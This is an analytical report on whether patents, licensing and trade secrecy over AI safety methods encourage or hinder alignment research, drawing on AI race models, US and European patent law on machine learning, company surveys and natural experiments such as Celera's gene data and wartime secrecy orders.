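The result changes if customers or the law require safety. The rival must then work slowly and safely and earns $3m, while the owner earns $6m. A licence would raise the rival's earnings by $2m and lower the owner's by $1m, so both gain if the rival pays $1.5m for it. An exclusive right therefore gives a careful developer a lead only over rivals that must also be careful. Even then, the owner may earn more by licensing the method, unless there is also a large prize for finishing first.

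### When one developer's lead makes everyone safer

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some capability and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in a disaster for everyone. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each of the other teams, where e is the enmity between teams, and a disaster is worth 0 to all of them.

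Suppose the teams know one another's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake a leader with safety s, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which is then roughly its probability of success. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is s × (1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is not worthwhile as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader sets its safety at that level. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.8, its safety is 0.375 and the chance of disaster is 62.5%. A bigger lead makes the winner safer, which is the best argument for letting a careful developer keep its safety method to itself.

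Armstrong and colleagues do not include safety methods in their model, but they are easy to add. For example, a method could halve the points a team loses for each unit of safety, with the lead kept at 0.3 and the enmity at 0.8.

| Who has the method | Highest safety the winner can afford | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0.375 | 62.5% |
| Only the team that is behind | 0.33 | 67% |
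| Both teams | 0.75 | 25% |
| Only the team that is ahead | 1 | 0% |

Sole ownership gives the best result if the owner is already ahead, because its rival would have to abandon nearly all precautions to overtake it. If the team that is behind owns the method, the result is worse than if nobody had it, because the leader faces a closer competitor and cuts its own precautions to stay in front. A patent goes to whoever invents the method, and that may well be a developer that is behind on capability. The advantage of sole ownership over sharing also disappears if the teams consider losing as bad as a disaster (an enmity of 1). The winner's safety is then 0.6 whether the leader keeps the method or shares it.

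An exclusive right could also help by driving some competitors out of the race. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, more teams usually mean more danger. When no team knows anyone's capability and each considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster, safety on a scale from 0 to 1 is 0.5 with two teams and 0.2 with five, if capability and risk-taking count equally. But developers who lack a safety method will not leave the race unless their customers or the law require one.

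Stafford, Trager and Dafoe's *Safety Not Guaranteed* adds a further condition, using a model of rival states. If the states are only moderately hostile or the one behind is not very capable, the one behind does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. If they are highly hostile and the one behind is close to the leader, it is willing to cut corners. A lead is safest when it is too large for anyone to try to close. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some evidence from people. The experiment had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development, varied the risk that unsafe players themselves faced, and found that falling behind led participants to develop unsafely. A laboratory game is very different from a company with a board and lawyers, but the result is a reason not to assume that rivals without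 a safety method will slow down.

### When every developer's safety counts

In *Racing to the Precipice*, only the winner's safety matters. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, instead assumes that three developers each build an advanced system, and that a catastrophe from any of them destroys what all three hoped to earn. In the baseline, the chance of catastrophe is 75% if they race. Gan takes this figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and treats it as the upper end of a range. Each developer contributes a third of the accumulated danger.

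This makes sole ownership look much worse. If one of the three had a perfect safety method and the others carried on as before, the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to about 60%. If all three had a method that removed half of the danger, it would fall to 50%. Starting from 25%, Gan's lower case, it would fall to 17% and 13% respectively. These figures are arithmetic based on Gan's set-up and assume a fixed speed of development.

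In Gan's model, the three racing developers will also give up little for safety. Each accepts another month of delay only if it removes about 33 times as much danger as would justify the delay for all three together. Each counts only a third of the danger it creates and fears losing the lead. The 33-fold comparison includes only the developers' losses.

Sharing a method does not deliver its full benefit either, because developers respond to lower danger by going faster. Gan considers a case where safety research becomes 25% more productive at all three developers. If they kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But they raise the share of their computing power they put into capability research from 50% to 61%, so the chance falls only to 66%. A standard has the same weakness. Making every developer put 25% of its computing power into safety, up from 5%,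 lowers the chance to about 54%, while a rule that also limited speed would lower it to 4%. Gan finds that publishing all capability findings would remove the race, but warns that publishing safety findings has different effects.

Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model by Robert Trager and colleagues in which the effect of a safety improvement depends on how cautious companies already are. Companies that hold back for the sake of safety may use a small improvement to take more risks, and competition can erase the whole benefit. Companies that already push performance as far as they practicably can have no room to do this, so any safety improvement reduces risk. On this account, sharing a method does the most good among the least careful developers, who are also likely to offer the least for a licence.

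Sharing a safety method can also narrow the gap between developers. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) models companies that divide their computing power between safety and performance. In the model, if safety greatly reduces performance, subsidies that bring the companies closer in capability make the race more dangerous. If it reduces performance only a little, the companies stay safe even when they are equally capable. A shared filter that only blocks harmful answers should not make a slower developer much more capable. A training method that makes models both safer and more useful could, so the argument for keeping it private is stronger.

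An owner could also use its right to bargain for something other than money. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), a preliminary draft, models a deal in which a leading state shares some of its discoveries and a weaker one agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. This can succeed where cash would fail, because a leader that is far enough ahead has no reason to keep paying, whereas shared knowledge lets the weaker state resume the race if the leader breaks its promise. When the rewards for winning are high, the deal works only if the gap between the two states is neither too small nor too large. A developer might similarly license a safety method to rivals that agreed to slow down, but the rivals would have to value the method more than the lead they gave up. Discoveries that also improved the rivals' products would be easier to trade this way than a method that mainly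 benefited third parties.

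## What patents and secrecy protect: the law and company surveys

A developer can sell a safety method, or trade it for a promise to slow down, only if its rivals cannot simply take it. To be patented in the United States, a method must be new, not obvious to a specialist, and the kind of thing that patents cover, a requirement lawyers call eligibility. Abstract ideas are not eligible, and American courts treat mathematics as abstract. Most alignment methods are mathematics run on a computer, so eligibility matters much more for them than for inventions such as engines.

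The Supreme Court set the current test in *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank* (2014). A judge first asks whether the patent's claims, the numbered sentences that define what the owner may forbid, are directed to an abstract idea. Claims that are directed to an abstract idea survive only if they add an inventive concept that makes them significantly more than the idea.

### The court and the patent office disagree

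The Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit, which hears American patent appeals, first applied this test to machine learning in April 2025, in *Recentive Analytics v. Fox*. Recentive had patented the use of machine learning to schedule live events and to choose which programmes a broadcaster shows in each region. It argued that its system was more than generic because it updated the schedules with real-time data. The judges ruled that the patents described no improvement to the machine learning itself, and that doing a human task faster does not make a method eligible. IPWatchdog's *SCOTUS Scraps Recentive’s Petition Seeking Clarity on Eligibility for Machine Learning Claims* (2025) reports that they limited the ruling to patents that apply generic machine learning to new data, and that they expected the field to produce eligible improvements. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case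 in December 2025.

Later panels have been strict. In February 2026, the same court ruled against a machine-learning patent that its owner had asserted against Amazon, according to Mealey's *Federal Circuit Finds Another AI Patent Directed At Abstract Concepts* (2026). In July 2026 it decided *Dental Monitoring v. Align*, about software that uses patients' photographs to check how well their dental aligners fit. One claim required a neural network trained on more than 1,000 labelled images of teeth. The law firm Sterne Kessler reports that the judges considered training on data from the relevant field a normal part of machine learning, which could not save the claim. The patents also hurt the owner's case by listing ready-made networks from Google and Microsoft that would do the job. The decision does not bind later panels, but it extended *Recentive* from scheduling to image analysis.

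The patent office has moved the other way. *Ex parte Desjardins* concerned Google's application to patent a training method from DeepMind, its AI laboratory. A model that learns a second task tends to lose its skill at the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The method estimates which of the model's parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) matter most to the first task, then limits how far later training can change them. The office's appeal board had, on its own initiative, called this an unpatentable algorithm. In September 2025, the office's new director, John Squires, overruled the board. According to Cooley's *Ex Parte Desjardins* (2025), he agreed that the claims involved mathematics but found that they improved how the model itself operates, saving memory and reducing complexity.

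The office made the decision binding on its appeal board that November, and a month later Kim (2025), in *Advance notice of change to the MPEP*, wrote it into the manual that examiners use. The effect shows in appeals against examiners who had found an invention ineligible. Borella and DeGroft (2026) counted 977 decisions on such appeals in 2025. The board sided with the examiner in 88.3% of them in the first nine months and in 75.4% in the last three. In the unit that examines computer architecture and software, the last-quarter figure was 48.3%. The last-quarter figures are based on small numbers of cases and cover software in general. Applicants can also file a sworn statement on why a specialist would see a technical advance in the invention. Glass and Keane (2026), in *Patent Eligibility Bulletin*, say that the office reports early success for applicants who have done so.

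A developer could therefore obtain a patent on a training method fairly easily and then lose it in court when it tries to enforce it. Kiklis (2026), in *USPTO-Fed. Circ. Split Complicates Machine Learning Patents*, says that the patent office and the Federal Circuit give completely different answers on whether machine learning is eligible. The Supreme Court has not settled the matter, and on 16 November 2026 it turned away two more petitions about computer-related inventions (Brachmann, 2026, *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit’s Section 101 Analysis*). Denying a petition does not decide who is right, but it leaves the Federal Circuit's approach in force wherever a patent reaches court.

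### How a safety method might fare

None of these cases involved a safety method, but they suggest how a patent on one might fare. A patent that claimed only Anthropic's first filter, a classifier trained on artificial conversations, would closely resemble the dental patent, except that it would deal with weapons questions instead of teeth. The second filter has a better chance because its first check reuses the main model's signals, which changes how the system runs and saves computing power. A method that changes how a model learns, so that it keeps its safe behaviour through later training, would be even closer to the DeepMind application.

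Some older rulings on computer security are encouraging. Kim's memo lists as eligible a way of scanning for viruses and a way of detecting suspicious activity with network monitors, both of which resemble the monitoring of AI systems. The memo also describes an email filter that was ruled ineligible. Its owner said that it improved on earlier filters, but the patent claims left out the features that were supposed to make it better.

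A developer should therefore claim a specific mechanism, not the result, to satisfy the Federal Circuit. The claims in *Dental Monitoring* and *Recentive* failed because they did not do this. The claims on animating speech in an older case, *McRO v. Bandai Namco*, survived because they set out particular rules for moving a character's lips. But a patent on one mechanism is easier to avoid. If it covers signals from certain layers of the model, a rival can read other layers. So narrow claims help a patent survive in court but reduce what a rival will pay for it.

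The European Patent Convention excludes mathematical methods and computer programs "as such", and the European Patent Office accepts a mathematical method only if it serves a technical purpose or is adapted to the workings of a computer. Under the office's guidelines for examiners, a neural network that detects irregular heartbeats in a monitoring device qualifies, but sorting documents by their textual content is not technical in itself. This could make a safety filter hard to patent, because it sorts conversations by meaning. European examiners also do not count a calculation as technical merely because it needs less computing than earlier ones, so the efficiency that might make Anthropic's second filter eligible for a patent in America would not be enough on its own in Europe.

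### Copying that nobody sees

To enforce a patent, its owner has to find out that somebody is using the invention. This is easy when a rival sells a copied drug, because anyone can buy a packet and test it. Use of a patented training method is harder to detect, because a developer trains the model on its own computers and releases only the finished model or access to it. Someone questioning that model might notice that it refuses dangerous requests well, but several methods could produce the same refusals. American courts can order a defendant to hand over its records, but only after the owner has given plausible grounds for a suit. Detection is easier when developers publish their methods, but a patent may give them a reason to publish less.

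An American patent on a method also covers only steps carried out in the United States, so a rival could run the training elsewhere. Congress partly closed this gap by letting patent owners act against imports made with a patented process. But in *Bayer v. Housey* (2003), the Federal Circuit held that this rule covers manufactured physical goods, not information. A trained model delivered over the internet looks much more like information, so the owner would need patents in every country with enough computing power for the training run.

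Weak enforcement would sharply reduce the $111m of research that a patent supported in the ten-developer example. Suppose that the inventor has a 30% chance of catching a rival that copies in secret, and that a court upholds the patent half the time. If the court then orders the rival to pay the $5m fee it avoided, copying costs the rival an average of $0.75m a year, and it will pay no more than that for a licence. All nine rivals would buy at that price, and the patent would support only about $53m of research. American judges can award up to three times the ordinary damages for deliberate infringement. If they always awarded the maximum, the patent would support about $82m. Because licences would be cheaper under weak enforcement, more developers could use the method.

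### Methods that age while the office decides

An owner can sue only after the patent office grants the patent, which in the United States typically takes more than two years from filing. If rivals copy the method in the example freely for the first two of its four useful years and pay for the last two, the patent supports research costing up to about $68m. The American office offers faster examination for an extra fee and aims to finish within about a year, which would raise the figure to $88m. An owner can later collect a reasonable royalty for use between the publication of the application and the grant, but only from a rival that knew of the application and only if the claims have not changed substantially.

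The DeepMind application shows how long the wait can be. According to Cooley, Google filed it in January 2019, and the examiner issued a final rejection for obviousness in December 2022. The appeal board upheld that rejection in March 2025 and added an eligibility objection. Squires later removed the eligibility objection, but the obviousness rejection still stood more than six and a half years after filing. Eligibility was not in dispute for most of that time, so looser rules on abstract ideas would not have made this patent quick.

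Delays in granting patents also hold up licensing. In *The Impact of Uncertain Intellectual Property Rights on the Market for Ideas*, Gans, Hsu and Stern (2008) followed young technology companies that licensed their inventions. Some signed deals while their applications were pending, but deals became considerably more likely once the patent office had approved the claims. The effect was stronger for technologies that stay useful for a long time. If a method may be obsolete in two years, the buyer has less reason to wait for the patent and the seller has less to gain from having one.

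### What secrecy protects

Secrecy takes effect at once, needs no examiner and does not depend on whether the law treats a mathematical method as an abstract idea. It is also most effective for hidden training methods, which patents protect least well because copying is hard to detect. Rivals usually cannot see these methods to copy them. Secrecy is therefore a more practical right than a patent for much alignment research.

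Trade secret law forbids much less, however. It prohibits theft, bribery and breach of confidence, but under the US Code, independent discovery and reverse engineering (working out how a product was made by examining it) are lawful. In *Kewanee Oil v. Bicron* (1974), the Supreme Court compared patent law to a barrier and trade secret law to a sieve. Leading developers work on the same problems with similar models, so a rival may well reach the same answer independently, and the first developer would then have no claim against it.

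A method used only in training is hard to reverse engineer, but a filter is easier because outsiders can test it thousands of times. A developer can forbid such testing in its terms of service, but those terms bind only people who have accepted them. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can study its parameters, but can rarely tell from them how the model was trained.

Secrets probably leak most through staff who change jobs. California, where several of the largest developers are based, does not enforce most agreements that stop staff from joining a competitor. Federal law does not let a judge bar people from a new job merely because of what they know. Former employees may not hand over confidential code or results, even from memory. But a researcher who has learned that eight approaches fail will not try them again at the next company, and the old employer would find it very hard to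 prove that this was misuse.

A secret is also hard to sell because, as Arrow pointed out, buyers must see information before they can judge it. Confidentiality agreements partly solve this, but a large developer whose own staff are already working on something similar may hesitate to sign one with a small safety company, because it might later have to prove that it had the idea first. A patent lets the seller explain the method openly and still charge for it, which is the clearest advantage of a patent for a company that trains no models.

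In the example, a developer that trains models earns $32m from using the method itself, even if everyone copies it. Keeping the method secret adds only the business that the developer wins from rivals without it, and brings in no licence fees.

Regulation may make secrets harder to keep. The European Union's AI Act requires companies to give regulators technical documents on how they test certain systems and reduce their risks. *2025 AI IP Year in Review* (Hopfinger and Kenton, eds., 2025) includes an article arguing that this weakens secrecy and gives companies a reason to patent what they can no longer hide. The article probably overstates the risk to secrecy, because the Act also requires authorities to protect trade secrets in the files they receive. Companies may face more pressure to disclose from customers and outside testers, who are unlikely to trust a safety method that its owner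 refuses to describe.

### What companies say they rely on

For decades, economists have asked companies how they protect the returns on research. *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (Levin, Klevorick and colleagues, 1987) surveyed about 650 research managers in 130 lines of American business, who rated each form of protection from 1 (not at all effective) to 7 (very effective). *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Wesley Cohen, Richard Nelson and John Walsh, 2000) reported a 1994 survey that asked 1,478 research laboratories in American manufacturing what percentage of their innovations each method had protected effectively. Both surveys asked separately about new products and new processes (better ways of making something).

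| Form of protection | Levin and colleagues: products (out of 7) | Levin and colleagues: processes (out of 7) | Cohen and colleagues: products | Cohen and colleagues: processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patents, to prevent copying | 4.3 | 3.5 | 35% | 23% |
| Secrecy | 3.6 | 4.3 | 51% | 51% |
| Being first | 5.4 | 5.1 | 53% | 38% |
| Sales and service | 5.6 | 4.6 | 43% | 31% |
| Learning to produce more cheaply | 5.1 | 5.0 | not asked | not asked |
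| Manufacturing strength | not asked | not asked | 46% | 43% |

Patents come last in the table for processes in both surveys. Most safety methods are processes, since they are ways of training or running a model that the customer never sees. Managers in Levin's survey rated patents on processes even lower as a source of royalties than as a barrier to copying (3.3 against 3.5). In Cohen's survey, only 28% of laboratories that had patented a product mentioned licensing revenue as a reason, among others such as stopping copies and having something to trade in disputes. Selling licences to rivals, which would pay for much of the research in the ten-developer example, is thus a minority use of patents even among companies that have them.

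The managers Levin surveyed rated patents highly in drugs and several branches of chemicals, and low in most other industries. The reason they gave is that a molecule has an exact description, so a court can tell whether two molecules are the same, and a slightly different one may not work. Managers most often said that patents in general are limited by competitors legally inventing around them. The survey estimated that patents raise the cost of imitation by about 40 percentage points for new drugs and 25 to 30 for chemicals, but only 7 to 15 in electronics.

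Neither survey covered software companies. Graham, Merges and colleagues (2009), in *High Technology Entrepreneurs and the Patent System*, surveyed 1,332 American technology companies founded since 1998. Executives at biotechnology start-ups considered patents one of their most important ways of profiting from inventions, while those at software start-ups ranked moving first highest and patents last. About a quarter of software companies drawn from a general business register held or had applied for patents, compared with about two-thirds of software companies with venture capital. Many start-ups left major inventions unpatented because of the cost of getting and enforcing a patent. Across the whole sample, executives described patents as a fairly weak incentive to invent.

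The American government has put questions like these to a much larger sample since 2008. *Innovation and Appropriability* (Mezzanotti and Simcoe, 2023) analyses its business research survey for 2008 to 2015. On average, companies considered patents less important than trade secrets, trademarks or copyright. But the few companies that patented accounted for an overwhelming share of research spending, and larger companies used every form of protection more. In 2018, about three-quarters of companies that carried out or funded research called trade secrets important, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. The largest AI developers are closer to the big research spenders than to the average company, so they may use patents more than the survey average suggests, though this wouldn't show that patents are the reason they spend so much on research.

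Alignment research resembles software far more than drugs. A safety method has no exact chemical formula, rivals can reach the same result in several ways, and a copy inside a private training run leaves little trace. A drug company spends years on trials before it can sell anything, and a competitor could copy the pill soon after launch, so without a patent the company could easily lose money on a successful drug. A developer can often start using a new safety method within months and gets some benefit immediately.

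These surveys record what managers believe about protection in general. They did not cover safety methods, or how much more a company would spend if its protection were stronger. Taylor (2020), in *Patent Eligibility and Investment*, came nearer to the spending question by surveying 475 venture capital and private equity investors, 39% of whom said they would be somewhat or much less willing to invest if fewer software patents were available. That group may include the people who would finance a start-up selling safety methods. But the investors were predicting their own behavior, and such predictions can differ widely from what happens when the law changes.

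## Natural experiments on patents, secrecy and later research

Studies of what companies and scientists actually did do not rely on predictions, but comparing protected inventions with unprotected ones can mislead. Companies patent their most promising inventions, and promising inventions attract later research whoever owns them. Ideally, an economist would separate the effect of protection from the effect of promise by granting exclusive rights at random. Governments do not run such trials, but accidents of law, history or office routine sometimes come close by protecting some inventions and leaving similar ones open for reasons unrelated to their promise. Economists call these natural experiments.

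Nobody appears to have found a natural experiment of this kind in alignment research. The known cases involve national patent laws, drugs, genes, laboratory mice and medical scanners. Some show whether stronger rights lead to more research. Others show whether ownership of an existing invention slows follow-on research, meaning later work that builds on that invention.

### Stronger patent laws in 60 countries

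The widest study that Budish and colleagues reviewed, Lerner's *The Empirical Impact of Intellectual Property Rights on Innovation*, covers the 60 largest economies between 1850 and 1999. It identifies 177 significant changes in their patent laws, such as a longer term or a lower fee. Lerner left out changes in how much a patent covers, because one broader patent can replace several narrower ones, so the number of applications could fall even if invention did not.

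For each change, he compared patent applications two years before with applications two years after. He then subtracted the growth the country would have had at the same rate as ten countries with long records. For example, if applications rose from 10,000 to 11,000 while the ten countries' total grew by 15%, the adjusted change is 1,000 minus 1,500, a fall of 500. The table shows the average change in yearly applications.

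| Change in the law | Residents applying at home | Residents applying in Britain | Foreigners applying in the country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger patents, before adjustment | +2,424 | −27 | +8,662 |
| Stronger patents, adjusted | −932 | −100 | +5,617 |
| Weaker patents or a mixed change, adjusted | −408 | −137 | +501 |

Foreign applications rose sharply after a country strengthened its patents. This confirms that the changes mattered to applicants, but the rise is weak evidence of more invention, since foreign companies may have started filing for things they had already invented. Applications in Britain are a better guide to residents' inventiveness, because British patent law stayed fairly constant. Residents of countries that strengthened their laws filed about 100 fewer applications a year in Britain, against an average of 739 across the whole sample. But residents of countries that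 weakened their laws or made mixed changes also filed less there, so the decline doesn't show that stronger patents discourage invention, though Lerner found no sign that they increase it.

Governments may also change patent law because invention is already rising or falling. Lerner checked for this by using changes that followed two international agreements obliging countries to strengthen patent protection, and the results held. He accepts that patent counts are a crude measure of invention and that some effects may take more than five years to appear.

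Lerner's *Patent Protection and Innovation Over 150 Years* (2002), a longer version of the analysis, reports that strengthening patents had a more positive effect on invention in richer countries and in countries where protection had been weak. The United States is rich and its courts give machine-learning patents little protection, so a reform there might do better than the average reform in the sample, though it would not change what developers earn abroad.

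Lerner also reports that when some countries strengthened their drug patents, foreign companies expanded there and hired local scientists away from basic research, often to do applied work such as getting existing drugs approved. The same could easily happen in alignment research, where qualified people are also scarce. A developer that expected royalties might hire them from universities and non-profit groups, and its spending on safety would then rise by much more than the amount of research done.

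### Drugs that take a long time to test

Patents may also influence which projects companies choose, because longer trials leave a company less time to sell a drug before its patent expires. Trials of drugs for late-stage cancer are shorter than trials of treatments for early-stage cancer or of ways to prevent it, because researchers can tell sooner whether patients live longer. In *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?*, Budish, Roin and Williams found that private investment in cancer research leans towards projects with shorter trials, which appears to cause a large loss of years of life.

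The two explanations in their model are the fixed patent term and short-termism, where companies give too little weight to distant profits. If short-termism is the main cause, a longer patent will not help much, because short-sighted companies put little value on extra income that arrives so late.

Like cancer prevention, a method for averting rare catastrophes may need years of use before anyone can tell whether it works, while a method that stops a chatbot from inventing facts shows results within weeks. Exclusive rights would then encourage developers to work on the chatbot problem first, even if total spending rose. But developers do not need a regulator's approval before they use a safety method, so they can use it and sell licences while they are still collecting evidence. Testing therefore does not use up the patent term as it does for drugs.

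Budish and colleagues consider three remedies: changing patents, subsidizing the neglected research, and letting regulators approve drugs on evidence available sooner than survival data. For AI, the equivalent of that early evidence would be a test that buyers trusted as a stand-in for long-term safety. Such a test would let developers start selling sooner without changing anyone's rights, but they might learn to pass it without making their systems much safer.

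### Celera's genes

In the 1990s, the publicly funded Human Genome Project set out to sequence human DNA, meaning to work out the order of its chemical units. Its members had to post each gene on an open website within 24 hours of sequencing it. Celera, a private company formed in 1998, competed with the project and published an incomplete draft in 2001. Anyone could look at Celera's data after promising not to pass them on or use them commercially. Drug companies reportedly paid between $5m and $15m a year for the data, and anyone who wanted to sell a product based on a Celera gene had to negotiate a licence.

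Celera's control rested on contracts, not patents, and lasted two years at most. The public project had resequenced all of Celera's genes by 2003, and each gene became free to use once it was resequenced. Williams (2010), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, used this to measure how temporary ownership affects later research.

She compared 1,682 Celera genes with 2,851 genes that the public project released in 2001. By 2009, scientists had published an average of 1.2 papers linking each Celera gene to a disease or other trait, and 2.1 for each public gene. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests based on 3.0% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the public ones.

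Part of this gap arose because some public teams had started with genes known to matter in medicine, which left Celera with less promising ones. When Williams accounted for the number of papers published on each gene before 2001, the gap shrank from 0.88 papers to 0.33.

Williams then used two tests that do not depend on comparing Celera's genes with better ones. The first followed the same gene over time and found that research on it picked up in the first year after it became free. The second compared 1,047 Celera genes that the public project reached in 2002 with 635 that it reached in 2003. Earlier research on a gene did not predict the year in which the project reached it, so the extra year of ownership was close to random. The yearly number of papers on the two groups soon converged. But by 2009, scientists had linked a smaller share of the later group to any trait, which suggests that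 the research lost during the extra year had not been made up. Taking the tests together, Williams estimates that Celera's control reduced later research and products by 20–30%.

In principle, Celera could have licensed every worthwhile project, but Williams suggests several reasons why it did not. Celera did not know what other companies' research would cost, the same problem the ill-informed licensor has in the ten-developer example. It also seems to have negotiated most licences after the other company had done its research, when that company was in a weak bargaining position. To get a licence, a company had to tell its findings to Celera, which was developing gene-based products of its own. Celera did let academics use the data for non-commercial research, but some were unsure what the terms allowed. One scientist did not know whether she could share the data with her graduate students.

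The study does not establish whether Celera did more harm than good. After Celera entered the race, the public project moved its target date from 2005 to 2003, and many observers credit Celera for that. If the prospect of owning genes drew Celera in, getting the whole genome two years earlier could outweigh the lost research on 6% of it. Some scientists may also have switched from Celera's genes to others, so total research probably fell by less than the gap suggests.

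Some of this carries over to alignment research. Celera's control was brief and still had lasting effects, which matters if safety methods are useful for only a few years. A developer asking a rival for a licence would also have to reveal something about its plans, perhaps including an unreleased model. But a developer that cannot use one filter can try to build another, whereas nobody can invent around a gene, so the loss from a single protected method should be smaller. Celera also faced a public competitor that everyone knew would soon make the same genes free, and no public project is doing this for developers' safety methods.

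Research on laboratory mice gives a similar result. DuPont held rights over certain kinds of genetically engineered mice, and in the late 1990s it agreed with the US National Institutes of Health to relax its terms for academic scientists. According to Williams, *Of mice and academics* (Murray and colleagues, 2008) compared papers on these mice with papers on similar mice that the agreements did not cover. After DuPont relaxed its terms, citations to papers on its mice rose by 20–40% relative to the others. The study also found evidence that restrictions had made the research less varied.

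Scientists need other people's engineered mice for their experiments, much as academics who study alignment need access to a developer's models or training data. The gain in variety may matter most for alignment academics, since developers have the least reason to fund new approaches to alignment. The study covered only academics, though, so it doesn't show whether rival companies would also have used the mice more.

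### Why patented genes gave a different answer

Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation?*, studied genes that companies and universities had tried to patent and found that patents had no important effect on later research. This seems surprising given the Celera result, which Williams also worked on.

The two economists matched the gene sequences in American patent applications with later scientific papers and commercial investment. They found that patented genes were already more valuable than unpatented ones before they were patented, so a plain comparison would make patents look good for later research. They therefore compared genes in successful applications with genes in rejected ones. They also used the fact that some patent examiners approve far more applications than others, so whether a gene was patented depended partly on which examiner handled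 the application. Both approaches reached the same conclusion.

The most likely explanation for the difference is that Celera controlled access to the data, so users had to accept its terms before they saw anything. A patent leaves the information open to everyone, and its owner can only sue the users it catches. Williams cites surveys of biomedical researchers, which found that restricted access to materials, data or software does appear to change which projects scientists choose.

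The two results can both be right, because the studies also made different comparisons. The patent study compared genes whose patent applications succeeded with genes whose applications were rejected. If scientists avoided genes with pending applications, they would have avoided both groups alike, and the comparison would not show it. The Celera study would detect this caution because it compared owned genes with genes that were free from the start.

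For alignment research, the Celera result is probably the better guide to the effects of secrecy, and the gene-patent result to the effects of patents. The Celera result is more worrying because developers can protect hidden training methods more easily by secrecy than by patent. A secret method may hold back later research even more than Celera did, since Celera let everyone read its data. But gene patents may be a poor guide to software patents, where one product can involve many inventions with different owners.

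### Patents that judges struck down

Court rulings provide evidence from other technologies. In *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, Galasso and Schankerman (2015) studied 1,357 Federal Circuit decisions from 1983 to 2008 on whether a patent was valid. A computer randomly assigns three judges to each case, and the majority decides. Some judges voted against patents only 24% of the time and others 76% of the time, so whether a patent was upheld depended partly on which judges were assigned.

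The economists calculated how likely each panel was to strike down a patent, using only its judges' votes in other cases. If three judges vote against patents 30%, 40% and 50% of the time, for example, at least two of them will vote that way in about 35% of cases. They then counted how often later patents cited each disputed patent in the five years after the decision. Applicants have to cite relevant earlier patents even if a court has struck them down, so more citations suggest more follow-on invention.

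Based on the random panels, losing a patent raised citations from other owners by an estimated 50%, with a margin of error from about 3% to about 120%. This implies that the patents had held later invention about a third below the level it would otherwise have reached. The rise began only after two years, so it probably reflects new research and not publicity from the ruling. A plain comparison of patents that survived and patents that fell showed no significant difference, but it is misleading because an owner whose technology is becoming more valuable will spend more on defending it.

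The effect also varied widely between patents, and for most it was too small to distinguish from zero. It was significant in computers and communications, electronics, and medical instruments (a group that includes biotechnology). The economists found no effect in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technology, and they attribute the pattern to how products are put together and who owns the parts. A computer may use many inventions belonging to many companies, so a newcomer needs several licences, and a single failed negotiation can stop the project.

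The whole effect came from patents owned by large companies. More small inventors built on those patents after the companies lost them. When the owner was a small or medium-sized company, losing the patent made no measurable difference.

These results apply to AI better than the gene studies do, because AI belongs with computers and communications, and its largest developers are big companies whose methods smaller safety companies might want to improve. If the pattern holds, large developers' patents would cause most of the harm to follow-on research, with little coming from those of small safety companies. The small companies also need patents most. A rule that gave them stronger protection than large developers would fit this evidence, though a large developer could avoid this rule by buying the small company or its patents.

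However, these were unusually valuable patents. Only about one American patent in 2,000 from the 1980s and 1990s reached this court over its validity, and owners do not usually pay for such litigation to defend an invention that nobody wants to use. This may help explain why gene patents in general did so little harm, even though biotechnology is in one of the affected groups. The disputed patents were also ten years old on average. The effect was larger when the economists dropped the oldest patents, and it disappeared for patents more than 15 years past filing. A patent on a safety method that is obsolete after four years could therefore do harm for the method's whole useful life.

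Galasso and Schankerman point out that removing a patent is not the same as never granting one. Every invention in their sample already existed, and its owner had had years of protection, so the court cases cannot show how many of the inventions would not have been made without patents.

The ten-developer example assumed that the patent on a $60m method blocked half of the later methods, which put the threshold for other funding at 62%. Findings from these studies can replace that assumption. The table shows how the threshold changes with the size of the loss, assuming that cheap and expensive projects are affected equally.

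| Share of later methods lost | Where the figure comes from | The patent is better if the chance of other funding is below |
|---|---|---|
| None | Gene patents | 79% |
| 20–30% | Celera's genes | 67–71% |
| One third | Patents struck down by judges | 66% |
| One half | The example's own assumption | 62% |

Even the difference between the gene patents and the court cases moves the threshold by only 13 percentage points. In this example, whether anyone else would fund the first method matters more. However, the table counts only one later method, and a longer sequence would give the losses more weight. The table also leaves out the owner's extra income from licensing later work.

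### Inventions the government kept secret

Secrecy is hard to study because a company that keeps a method secret usually leaves no public record of it. *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (Daniel Gross, 2019) avoids this problem by studying patent applications that the US government kept secret during the Second World War. The US patent office issued secrecy orders on more than 11,000 applications, with the most in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. An order stopped the office from examining the application and prohibited the inventor from disclosing the invention or filing abroad. The government lifted nearly all the orders at once when the war ended, so the timing was unrelated to how ready any particular invention was for others to use.

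Gross found that the orders reduced follow-on invention and held back commercial use. They also seem to have kept sensitive technology out of public view, as intended.

The closest parallel is a developer that withholds the details of a filter so that attackers cannot learn to defeat it. Gross's results suggest that such secrecy can work, but that it also keeps other developers from improving on the filter. The government was protecting the country and could weigh the gains and losses for everyone, whereas a developer has a commercial reason to overstate the danger of publishing, because secrecy also protects its lead.

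We cannot learn from the orders whether the prospect of secrecy leads to more research, because inventors did not choose them and could not use them to charge customers more. An AI developer's secret might also have a smaller effect than a wartime order, because staff who move between developers can spread an idea within months. Or it might have a larger effect, because a trade secret has no equivalent of the end of the war, when all the secrets came out together.

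### Radiation accidents and safer scanners

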